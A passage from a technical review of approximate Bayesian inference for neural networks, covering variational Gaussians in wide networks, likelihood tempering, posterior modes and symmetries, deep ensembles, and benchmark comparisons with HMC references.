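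In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) studied linear networks with one hidden layer and standardised inputs. They calculated a width beyond which every weight in the best factorised fit is certain to have a mean of exactly zero. With one input, 100 observations with noise variance 1, and a least-squares slope of 1, that width is 10,000 hidden units. Beyond it, the fitted slope has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation close to 1, as under the prior. The exact posterior, at infinite width, has a mean slope of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

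For odd non-linear activations, the proof by Coker and colleagues is similar. The optimal $q$ cannot be worse than the prior, which limits its KL divergence from the prior to a constant that doesn't depend on the width. With one hidden layer, the mean prediction differs from the prior's by at most an amount proportional to that divergence divided by $\sqrt M$. The bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths, but in practice the effect appears at much smaller widths than they suggest. With two observations, at −1 and 1, tanh networks of more than about 1,000 units predicted values within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero.

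ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the best factorised fit for a wide ReLU network does not return to the prior. The average output of a ReLU unit under the prior is positive and varies with the input. Raising the mean of every outgoing weight by $1/\sqrt M$ adds that average function to the prediction and increases the KL divergence by only 0.5 at any width. With one hidden layer, though, this function depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it helps only with data of roughly that shape. On the real and synthetic datasets they tried, ReLU fits also became less accurate as the networks widened, although it was unclear whether the fits were converging to the prior.

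*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) reports the same difference between activations with 500 observations. Factorised fits with 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units fell back to the prior, while ReLU fits did not. With 20 units per layer, the ReLU fits generally improved as depth increased from one to six layers. The paper's HMC runs gave even narrower uncertainty than the variational fits, perhaps because the chains explored the posterior poorly, so they are a weak reference for how wide it should be.

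The theorem on wide networks doesn't contradict the existence theorems, because it describes the $q$ with the highest ELBO rather than the best one in the family. For tanh networks both apply: widening the network adds better approximations to the family while moving the ELBO's optimum towards the prior. The resulting error is also unlike the one between the two clusters. A fit that has returned to the prior is far too uncertain at the data, whereas the fits to the two clusters were overconfident in the gap. (Coker and colleagues' theorem concerns factorised Gaussians and does not cover dropout.)

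### Turning down the KL term

If the KL term is too strong in wide networks, one remedy is to multiply it by a temperature $T$ below 1. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) does the equivalent by multiplying the log-likelihood by the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. It studies regression on many fixed random features, using a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. As the number of features grows, the optimal variance returns to the prior's without this adjustment but stays smaller than the prior's with it.

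In that model only the last layer is random. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how fast $T$ should fall with the width $M$ when both layers of a linear network are. The mean begins to respond when $T$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, but the variance responds only when $T$ is proportional to $1/M$. In one of their examples, with 40 observations and two inputs, the limits at infinite width are:

| | Mean prediction | Variance |
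|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Factorised fit, $T = 1$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Factorised fit, $T$ proportional to $1/\sqrt M$ | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Factorised fit, $T$ proportional to $1/M$ | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The last two rows use the best constant of proportionality for the mean and for the variance respectively. The constant that corrects the variance pushes the mean past its correct value to the least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa proved that no temperature of the form $\tau/M^c$, with $\tau$ and $c$ constant, recovers both the mean and the variance. Scaling by the number of parameters over the number of observations makes $T$ proportional to $1/M$, so in their network it gives the least-squares mean. With 40 observations and two inputs, it also leaves the variance too large. Whether the same conflict arises in non-linear or deeper networks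 is still open.

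## Does it matter that a single Gaussian misses most posterior modes?

When a posterior's peaks are far apart, minimising the KL divergence fits a single Gaussian to one of them. A neural network's posterior has an enormous number of peaks, so the Gaussian misses nearly all of them. The harm to the predictions depends on which functions the networks at the missed peaks compute.

### Copies of the same function

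Many of the missed modes are the reordered copies from the previous section, such as the 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) orderings of 50 hidden units, and missing them does no harm because they all compute the same function. With tanh units, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the number of copies by 2⁵⁰. Under the usual priors, which treat all units alike, these modes have identical shapes, as Rochussen (2024) notes in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

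ReLU networks have another symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but a Gaussian prior assigns the two versions different densities. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) give the same function, but the density of a standard Gaussian prior is about 90 times higher at the second pair. The posterior therefore has a ridge with a high point rather than a set of equal peaks.

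A Gaussian that spreads over two equivalent modes can predict worse than one that fits only one of them. Suppose two ReLU units have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1, so the network computes $|x|$. Swapping the units gives incoming weights −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between these two settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every $x$. A Gaussian broad enough to cover both modes therefore puts much of its probability on networks that predict badly. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that single-peaked fits can settle between equivalent modes. Its remedy, averaging $q$ over reorderings of the units, gave better predictions than an ordinary factorised Gaussian.

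### Different functions that fit about equally well

A Gaussian that misses a mode understates uncertainty if that mode fits the training data but makes different predictions on other inputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked for such modes by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counting the test images on which two networks chose different labels. Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units always choose the same labels, so they add nothing to this count.

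Within a single training run, the weights kept changing long after the predictions had mostly settled. Networks trained from different random starts had nearly perpendicular weight vectors. Different orderings of the hidden units could explain this, but not why the networks also disagreed about many labels while being about equally accurate.

Fort and colleagues then generated new networks around one trained solution, using dropout, random directions in weight space, and Gaussians fitted to the weights from late in training. They divided the disagreement by the error rate because a less accurate network can disagree on more images. For example, two ten-class networks that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, disagree on about 19% of images. Dividing by the 10% error rate gives 1.9, while two networks with the same predictions score 0.

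Dropout and Gaussian samples stayed close to the original network's predictions unless they also lost a lot of accuracy. Independent starts achieved more disagreement without that loss. (The Gaussians came from the path of training. Variational inference chooses its widths differently, so this isn't a direct test of a variational fit.)

*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also found several distinct modes in the predictions themselves, which symmetry alone cannot produce. It leaves open whether those modes would lie in one region of weight space after accounting for symmetries.

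### Several networks, or several Gaussians

The simplest way to cover several modes is to train several networks. A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, trains $M$ networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) interprets this as replacing the posterior with

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_{w_m},$$

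a set of equally weighted point masses at the trained weights $w_m$. Bernoulli dropout also puts its probability on points, but they are all projections of one learned vector, whereas training finds each point of an ensemble separately.

The ensemble's points have no width. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, give them some by fitting a Gaussian around each solution:

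$$q(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

They call this MultiSWAG because each Gaussian comes from SWAG. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which keeps training a network at a high or cyclical learning rate and records its weights along the way. The average of the recorded weights becomes the Gaussian's mean, and their scatter determines a covariance matrix with a limited set of correlations. Combining several SWAG fits was not entirely new in 2020, since Maddox and colleagues had already tested an ensemble of three, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out.

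MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble of the same size, but prediction is slower because it runs several networks drawn from each Gaussian. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 from each.

They also compared an ensemble with a reference posterior, which combined 200 HMC chains on a small regression problem. Fifty separately trained networks gave roughly the right uncertainty between clusters of data, where a factorised Gaussian was far too confident. The ensemble's predictive distribution moved quickly towards the reference as they added networks. Drawing more samples from the Gaussian hardly helped, because they came from the same poor fit.

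### How much of the gain comes from width?

That comparison changes two things at once, since the factorised Gaussian covers only one mode and may also be too narrow within it. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) make it possible to separate the two effects in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*. They trained several networks and started a sampling chain from each. Their sampler resembles HMC but omits the accept-or-reject step, which makes it faster but introduces a small bias. A single chain explores the region around one solution, a deep ensemble covers several solutions without exploring around any, and an ensemble of chains explores around several.

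These are some of their average log-likelihoods on test data (higher is better):

| Dataset | Weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
| MNIST | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
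| IMDB (film reviews) | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |

The share of the improvement that one chain or a deep ensemble achieves alone varies with the dataset and the network. On Ionosphere, one chain achieves nearly all of it. With the small network on Fashion-MNIST, one chain achieves 14% and a deep ensemble 81%. With the larger network on the same data, either one alone achieves more than 90%, so their improvements mostly overlap. On the film reviews, neither achieves much of it alone.

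The one-chain column probably overstates how well a single Gaussian would do, because a chain can follow the posterior's shape, including its correlations and curves, and can leave the mode where it started.

*Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, reports regression results that favour width more strongly. On a protein dataset, going from one network to an ensemble raised the log-likelihood only from −1.06 to −1.05, while sampling around each member raised it to −0.75. On a dataset on building energy use, the ensemble gained 0.33 and sampling added a further 0.13. The protein result may exaggerate the value of width. Sampling also cut the prediction error from 0.77 to 0.70, so part of the gain could come from finding better solutions than the original training did.

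Wilson and Izmailov's results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are also mixed. MultiSWAG clearly beat plain ensembles on badly corrupted images. On mildly corrupted ones, the width it adds around each mode helped most when there were only a few networks.

### Is an ensemble an approximate posterior?

Deep ensembles began as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and several papers that reported their good results called them non-Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov object to the label. A Bayesian ultimately needs the predictive distribution, an integral over weights that an ensemble can estimate. If two weight settings compute nearly the same function, the second adds little to the estimate, so when only a few settings can be used, it is better to take them from different modes. In *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Wilson puts the usual number of settings at 10 to 100. *The Case for Bayesian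 Deep Learning* (2020) makes the stronger claim that accurate predictions don't require "even a faithful approximation to the posterior".

They also argue that a deep ensemble responds to data as a posterior does. Its members are the same architecture trained several times, so they should come to agree as the data single out one explanation. Some other methods combine models because the combination can represent things that no single member can.

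D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) reply in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that finding diverse solutions doesn't guarantee sampling from the right distribution. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, adding members doesn't guarantee this either, because every member sits at a local peak and even an infinite ensemble leaves out everything between the peaks.

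In the one-weight regression from earlier sections, the posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. If the weight decay matches the prior, every random start ends at 2, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero for an ensemble of any size. In a real network, the ensemble members differ because the loss has many minima, and their spread depends on where the optimiser stops.

Weighting ensemble members equally is another problem. Suppose two modes are equally high but one is twice as wide in each of ten directions. The wider mode contains $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much posterior probability, yet an ensemble with one member in each mode gives them equal weight. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) says that the approximation works best when the modes are sharp and equally high. It warns that training runs from different starting points may converge to the same mode.

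In a space with many dimensions, samples rarely fall near the peak of a distribution. Samples from a Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions lie about 100 standard deviations from its centre, because small deviations in every direction add up. Sommer and colleagues therefore started each chain at a trained network and ran it for 50,000 steps before recording any samples.

The critics are right that a deep ensemble is not a sampling method, and more computation won't make it one. Its predictions may still be close to the exact posterior's, as they were on Wilson and Izmailov's small problem, but this has to be checked empirically. Good test scores don't establish it, because the usual losses are convex, so averaging the predictions of any set of networks gives a loss no worse than the networks' average loss, whether or not they approximate the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports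 that ensemble methods with convergence guarantees have not beaten plain ensembles.

### Paths between modes

There is good evidence that many of the modes are connected. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found curved paths between independently trained networks along which the loss stays low. This is called mode connectivity.

A linear network shows how extra units can create a path between modes. With one hidden unit, let the slope be the product $ab$ of an incoming and an outgoing weight, and suppose the data require a slope of 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both work, but any path between them passes through a slope of zero. With two hidden units, the incoming and outgoing weights can both be $(\cos t, \sin t)$, which gives a slope of $\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t = 1$ for every $t$. As $t$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, the weights reverse sign while the fit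 and the prior density stay the same.

This path doesn't help a single Gaussian much. The good settings form a ring, so a Gaussian must either cover only part of it or also cover the middle, where the weights and the slope are all zero. A curved, connected set of solutions can be as hard to fit as separate peaks.

In this example, all the settings on the path compute the same function, but that isn't generally true. Fort and colleagues built low-loss paths between their own trained networks and found that the predictions changed along the way, so two networks with equal loss aren't necessarily interchangeable.

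Straight low-loss paths between solutions would be more useful for a Gaussian approximation than curved ones. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues proposed the permutation hypothesis, which holds that suitably reordering the units in wide enough networks brings independently trained solutions into one basin, a region where straight lines between solutions have low loss. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) extended this to variational fits. It found pairs of fits that, after reordering, had no rise in loss on the line between them, both in shallow models and in deep convolutional networks.

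Two networks are easier to align by reordering than a whole ensemble. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, mixed the weights of five networks in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the mixtures were 68 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. The best reordering they found reduced the gap to 41 points. On CIFAR-10, reordering reduced it from 72 points to 15. Their network was fairly narrow and the search for reorderings is imperfect, so these results don't refute the hypothesis for wider networks.

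Reordering also leaves each network's function alone. If it does bring two networks that disagree into one basin, the disagreement comes with them, and that basin must contain different functions. Lion and colleagues tested how much diversity one basin holds by building ensembles inside it. In one version they trained a network for a while, then made five copies and finished training each with the data in a different order. In another they also trained the copies to imitate networks from other basins, a technique called distillation. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

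| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 93.01 | 73.44 | 55.36 |
| Five networks, one basin | 94.17 | 75.92 | 59.83 |
| Five networks, one basin, distilled | 94.46 | 77.56 | 62.61 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 94.43 | 78.15 | 62.85 |

Without distillation, averaging networks from one basin gives about half of a deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100 and three-fifths on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. With distillation, it gives nearly all of that gain, but partly because distillation also improves each network on its own. It is fairer to compare against a deep ensemble whose members were distilled in the same way. Averaging then adds 2.2 points within one basin and 3.2 across basins on CIFAR-100, and 3.9 and 4.6 points on Tiny ImageNet.

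A single basin therefore holds much more variety than Fort and colleagues' samples suggested. Fort and colleagues started from a finished solution, whereas Lion and colleagues branched off early in training. But the distilled version needs a complete deep ensemble to imitate, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to find this variety. For vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, the distilled ensembles remained further behind. These results are also about accuracy, and two equally accurate ensembles could differ in their uncertainty.

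### Do chains in different regions disagree?

Sampling gives a more direct view of the posterior than training does, if the chains move far enough. *Connecting the Dots* ran up to 12 chains per experiment on regression problems. In a seven-layer network, the chains occupied separate regions for the first layer's weights, overlapped much more in the middle layers, and concentrated again at the output. One probable reason is that the middle layers can be rearranged in more ways without affecting the result.

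The chains also gave clearly different predictions, even in a well-calibrated model. With few chains, the credible intervals were too narrow. Adding chains, or taking more samples from each, brought the intervals' coverage close to the stated level. So the regions that one chain misses matter for uncertainty, whether they are separate or just too far away to reach in the time available.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, sampled far more extensively, with up to 10,000 chains and 10 million samples. In networks with many more units than the task needs, the distributions of individual weights and pairs of weights became smooth and gap-free, and often looked like the prior. The predictive score stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. They take both findings as signs of a smooth, connected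 posterior that sampling can describe with a reasonable amount of computation.

The practical conclusion is sound, but neither finding shows that the posterior is connected. Plots of one or two weights at a time pool all the orderings of the units, which can fill in gaps that exist in the full space. The levelling-off would also happen with separate modes. If each chain's prediction is an independent draw with variance $V$, averaging $K$ of them leaves an excess squared error of $V/K$, so 20 chains already give 95% of the possible improvement over one chain.

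A factorised Gaussian could approximate the posterior poorly even if all the modes were connected. Kobialka and colleagues found that as the linear network above gains hidden units, every weight's distribution approaches the prior, which has mean zero, so the slope comes entirely from many small correlations between incoming and outgoing weights. A factorised Gaussian that matched every weight's mean and variance would still omit these correlations, the same weakness already seen in wide networks.

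## How accurate are these approximations in measured tests?

We can judge an approximate posterior by how close its predictions are to the exact posterior's, or by how useful its uncertainty is, for example whether its most uncertain predictions are wrong most often. An approximation can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, because the exact posterior is only as good as the model and prior behind it. Usefulness is far easier to measure because it requires only held-out data, while closeness requires a reference such as HMC.

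### The 2016 experiments with dropout

Gal and Ghahramani first tested dropout on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record. With dropout left on, the ReLU network still predicted badly far from the data, but its predictions varied more between passes as the distance grew, much like the uncertainty of a Gaussian process they fitted for comparison. With tanh units the spread levelled off, and they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible. The spread far from the data depends heavily on the choice of unit.

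The tanh networks ended training with almost the same spread whether they dropped 10% or 20% of their units. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that the spread converges to the Gaussian process's. But the two networks' spreads could be similar and still be wrong, and the comparison with the Gaussian process was by eye, on one record.

They also rotated a picture of the digit 1 in steps to produce 12 images, and ran each image through an MNIST classifier 100 times. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the rest 7. The class probabilities for the images labelled 5 varied extremely widely across runs, which would be a good reason to ask a person to label them.

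The numerical evidence for dropout comes from ten regression datasets. Gal and Ghahramani used networks with 50 hidden units and a keep probability of 0.95 or 0.995, and tuned the noise precision on validation data. They compared dropout with Graves's 2011 variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), an approximate Bayesian method that Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced in 2015. Dropout had the best average log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the lowest or joint lowest error on nine.

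The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gives to the observed value $y$, so higher is better. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, it is $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v) - (y-\mu)^2/(2v)$. If a forecast has the same errors as dropout but uses the dataset's mean squared error as its variance for every point, its average log-likelihood is −1.42 minus the logarithm of the root-mean-square error. The last column below gives this score for the eight datasets whose errors were reported precisely enough to calculate it.

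| Dataset | Graves | PBP | Dropout | Dropout's errors, fixed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.51 |
| Concrete strength | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 | −3.07 |
| Energy efficiency | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.93 |
| Power plant | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.80 | −2.81 |
| Protein structure | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.89 |
| Red wine quality | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.93 | −0.94 |
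| Yacht hydrodynamics | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 | −1.52 |
| Song release year | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 | −3.60 |

The last two columns differ by at most 0.06, and the fixed variance does better on two datasets, though it has a small unfair advantage because it comes from the test errors. Dropout's errors and a well-chosen noise level account for nearly all of its score. How the spread between passes varies from input to input has almost no measurable effect on these scores.

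Dropout helped somewhat. On the Boston data, the same network scored −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 without it, the latter about level with PBP. Part of the lead over PBP may also come from longer training, since the dropout networks made ten times as many passes through the data, and training them even longer improved the results considerably.

A better log-likelihood therefore shows that the predictions are better and their total variance is about right. But it is weak evidence about the epistemic part of that variance, as in the one-weight regression.

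In their last experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained an agent to collect rewards in a simulated two-dimensional world. When the agent explored by Thompson sampling with dropout, its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 batches for an agent that sometimes acted at random. The dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they thought was because it kept sampling random moves.

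### How close are the predictions to HMC's?

Izmailov and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a reference posterior. They trained a 20-layer image network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 pictures and drew 720 samples from its posterior in three HMC chains, using as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They then compared the averaged predictions of cheaper methods with HMC's, using two scores:

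- Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class first.
- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over images.

Suppose HMC assigns one picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and an approximation assigns 0.6 and 0.4. They agree on the top class, and the total variation is 0.1. For a second picture, HMC assigns 0.55 to cat and 0.45 to dog, and the approximation assigns 0.45 and 0.55. The total variation is again 0.1, but the top classes differ, so agreement over the two pictures is 50%.

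The corrupted images below are CIFAR-10 test images with one of 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, each applied at five strengths. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is a sampler that needs less computation than HMC and adds noise to training steps on small batches of data. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
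|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

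If we take the difference between HMC chains as the best attainable score, the factorised Gaussian closes 47% of the gap in total variation between a single network and that score on clean images. The ensemble closes 65% and the best sampler 78%. The Gaussian is clearly better than a single network, but it was the worst of the approximations tested. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat SGLD on this measure, but in their figures the ensemble is slightly behind. They did not test MC dropout.

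The factorised Gaussian's predictions were also more confident than HMC's, as the theory of narrow fits suggests. Yet the Gaussian and the ensemble were the best calibrated of all the methods. Moving away from the posterior improved calibration in this case because HMC was less confident than its accuracy justified.

HMC, the reference method, had the highest accuracy on clean images but the lowest on corrupted ones, slightly below even a single network. A method can therefore be more accurate on shifted data because it approximates the posterior less closely. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature, which sharpens the posterior, made HMC's predictions much more robust to image noise.

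About 91% of the HMC reference's predicted probabilities on clean test images passed Izmailov and colleagues' convergence check. But *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* found that agreement between the chains fell from 90% on the ordinary test set to below 60% on some other datasets. Artificial chains made by resampling the draws agreed more than 94% of the time on all the data, so the drop is unlikely to come from having too few samples. On datasets where the chains disagree this often, an approximation's disagreement with one HMC chain is weak evidence of how far the approximation is from the posterior.

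### A competition to match the reference

Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) organised a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which teams tried to reproduce the predictions of HMC samples. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives the scores of the top three. MedMNIST is a collection of small medical images. The regression score is a Wasserstein distance, for which lower is better.

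| Place and method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | Regression distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 2. MultiSWAG with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| 3. Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

The winner was a variational method. IVON fits a factorised Gaussian. According to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), it learns the variances implicitly, so it needs half as many trainable parameters as the usual approach. Multi-IVON combines several such fits. Wilson and colleagues report that every winning entry represented several modes, and they take this as evidence that covering multiple modes matters.

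So factorised Gaussians can be competitive when several are combined. We can't tell from the three scores how much of the success came from having several modes, because all of these entries used more than one. Even the winner ranked a different class first on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images.

There is also evidence that variational Gaussians are useful in ordinary training. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, IVON matched the accuracy of standard training on CIFAR-10 and gave a better running estimate of how well the network would do on new data.

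### Dropout against two references

Djupskås and colleagues ran the missing test of dropout in December 2025, on much smaller problems. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 except for a gap from −0.5 to 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 15%. The references were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers, sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC.

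All three methods predicted the true function better with more data. Both reference methods gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, whereas dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. More noise widened dropout's intervals by about the same amount everywhere.

In a two-dimensional version, the training data had a circular hole where the true function oscillated rapidly. Dropout's predictions had large errors in the hole, but their variance was no higher there than elsewhere. The Gaussian process was trained on only 500 points, compared with the network's 10,000, but its variance did rise in the hole.

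Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts recovered much of the missing uncertainty. A plain deep ensemble, which also uses different random starts but trains without dropout, looked even more like the references. So in this experiment, the useful variation came mainly from the random starts.

The study was limited to a single dropout rate in one dimension. The dropout network used ReLU units and the Bayesian network used tanh units, so their exact posteriors would have differed too. The weight decay stayed the same for all three dataset sizes. By Gal and Ghahramani's formula, this raises the implied noise variance tenfold between 15 and 150 points unless the prior changes. The evidence on interval widths consists of plots, with no measured distance from either reference.

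Djupskås and colleagues conclude that their results do not support dropout's claimed equivalence to a Gaussian process in practice, but say the method needs more tests before anyone rejects it outright. A poor match doesn't contradict the derivation, but it shows that dropout's best fit, or the one training finds instead, can lack the property people most want from it. The flat spread agrees with the two-cluster experiment by Foong and colleagues.

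In the 2016 carbon dioxide plots, the spread of dropout's predictions grew outside the range of the data, which seems to conflict with this result. Those networks had 1,024 units per layer and a different dropout rate, and either difference could explain the apparent conflict.

### Scores for usefulness

Tests of usefulness have their own scores:

- Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, and on 60 of 100 made with 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05.
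- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- The area under the accuracy–rejection curve averages the accuracy that remains as we discard the most uncertain predictions first. With four predictions, one of them wrong, it is about 0.94 if the wrong one is the most uncertain and 0.48 if it is the least.

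A classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated on data like its training set, but its uncertainty can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can also be calibrated while having no epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the calibration error depends on how one groups the predictions.

Methods closer to the posterior don't always get better scores. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether low confidence in a network trained on CIFAR-10 could be used to detect pictures of house numbers. HMC had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ensemble 0.85, but a method built for detecting unfamiliar inputs reached 0.99. With CIFAR-100 pictures, which are much more like the training data, the three had similar scores of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.88.

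### Shifted data

In the best-known early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested many methods on data increasingly unlike the training set. Izmailov and colleagues took their 16 kinds of image corruption from this paper. Gillis and Trappenberg summarise its results as showing that dropout is generally worse than deep ensembles under shift, especially at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also cite the paper's finding that a classifier calibrated on ordinary data can still be confidently wrong on shifted data.

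Charlie Steiner's *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* gives a more generous reading of the same study and a benchmark on heart scans. Steiner also puts ensembles first but describes all the methods as pretty close. Dropout was more competitive on the complicated tasks than toy problems would suggest, and variational inference did best on MNIST. According to later work by Gillis and Trappenberg, the ensembles' lead narrows somewhat once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

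### Turbulence and object detection

Newer applied studies show how much the results depend on the set-up. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained networks to reproduce a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow. The networks had 963 weights, few enough for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The researchers trained them on one region of the inputs and tested them on the whole range, then repeated this with training on the complementary region.

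The miscalibration area measures the gap between the predictions' stated and actual coverage. It is 0 when the two match and 0.5 at worst.

| Method | Error, first split | Miscalibration, first split | Error, second split | Miscalibration, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.485 | 0.059 | 0.439 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Deep ensemble of 40 | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
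| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.363 | 0.028 | 0.289 |

The variational Gaussian had the best coverage on the first split and nearly matched the ensemble's on the second, but its log-likelihood was worse than the ensemble's on both. Its error was smaller than the ensemble's on the first split and twice as large on the second. Grogan and colleagues suspect that it did well because of a lucky starting point.

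Dropout's coverage was close to the worst possible, but the test was hardly fair because the network dropped only 0.1% of its units. With 40 hidden units, about 96% of passes drop none of them, so nearly all passes give the same prediction. The result is more a warning about very low dropout rates than a general finding about the method.

The same problem doesn't arise in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026), which tested dropout rates from 1% to 25% on networks that find objects in photographs. It compared MC dropout with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random. These results use the best settings found for each method. Mean average precision is the standard accuracy score for object detection. Higher is better for both this score and the rejection score.

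| Detector | Method | Mean average precision | Calibration error | Accuracy–rejection area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

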